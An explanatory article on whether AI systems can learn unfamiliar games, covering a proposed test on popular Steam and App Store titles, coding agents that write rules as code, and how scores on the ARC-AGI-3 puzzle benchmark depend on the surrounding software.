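Atari and Sokoban are poor tests of whether a language model can learn a game, because people have been writing about both for over 40 years. In 2026, Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues proposed a harder test, in which an AI system must play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store without earlier training on them. It would get about as much practice as a person needs, which might be tens of hours, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*.

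They argue that reinforcement learning produces specialised systems that fail after small changes, and that language models succeed at games mostly with the help of software built for each game. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as writing that a language model faces "almost certain failure" on a game it has never seen. They make an exception for programming, which they regard as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback that AI has effectively mastered.

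That exception matters because an agent that can program can write a program to play the game instead of playing it directly. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, its controls and an empty file. The resulting programs beat all the built-in StarCraft II opponents that play by the rules, and won full games of Civilization. Both games are famous, so these results don't show how well the approach would work on an unfamiliar one.

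ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games released in March 2026, comes closer. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means matching them on every level.

Several agents approach these games by writing the rules as code. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the procedure:

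1. The agent tries some actions and writes a program that predicts the next screen.
2. A checker runs the program against everything recorded so far, and the agent corrects any wrong predictions.
3. A planner searches inside the program for actions that complete the level.
4. The agent carries out the plan in the real game and stops as soon as the screen differs from the prediction.

The last step involves interaction with the real game, which Lu and colleagues' frozen world models lacked. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) had already used rules written as code to beat a language model that chose moves directly, including in newly invented two-player games.

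Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 95% inside Schema, a system that writes and tests rules in this way. They reran the low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raises the Schema score somewhat but can't explain a gap of 82 points.

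Some of the progress does not depend on such a system. On the semi-private games, the best score was 0.5% in March and 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that mainly lets the model keep notes (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and 99.9% with OpenAI's own set-up (Digital Matters, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*). By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter from its provider (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

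The models' scores still depend heavily on the surrounding software, as Togelius and colleagues could point out, but that software isn't tailored to individual games. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score by enabling two general settings, one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses a long history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). People also remember their earlier reasoning when they play a puzzle game.

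"Almost certain failure" is therefore no longer true of small, unfamiliar puzzle games. But the proposed test is much harder than ARC-AGI-3, because popular commercial games have detailed moving images, many keep running while the player decides what to do, and some take dozens of hours to finish. ARC-AGI-3 also counts only actions in the game, not computation, and GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost $26,000.

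A test on unfamiliar games is better than Atari for showing whether a system can learn something new, since neither long practice nor a memorised strategy guide would help. It is less useful for explaining why a system fails, because the charts change every month, some games have no clear way to win, and a low score could come from poor vision, slow reactions or a bad plan. AtariBench's short runs and simple questions can separate some of these causes.
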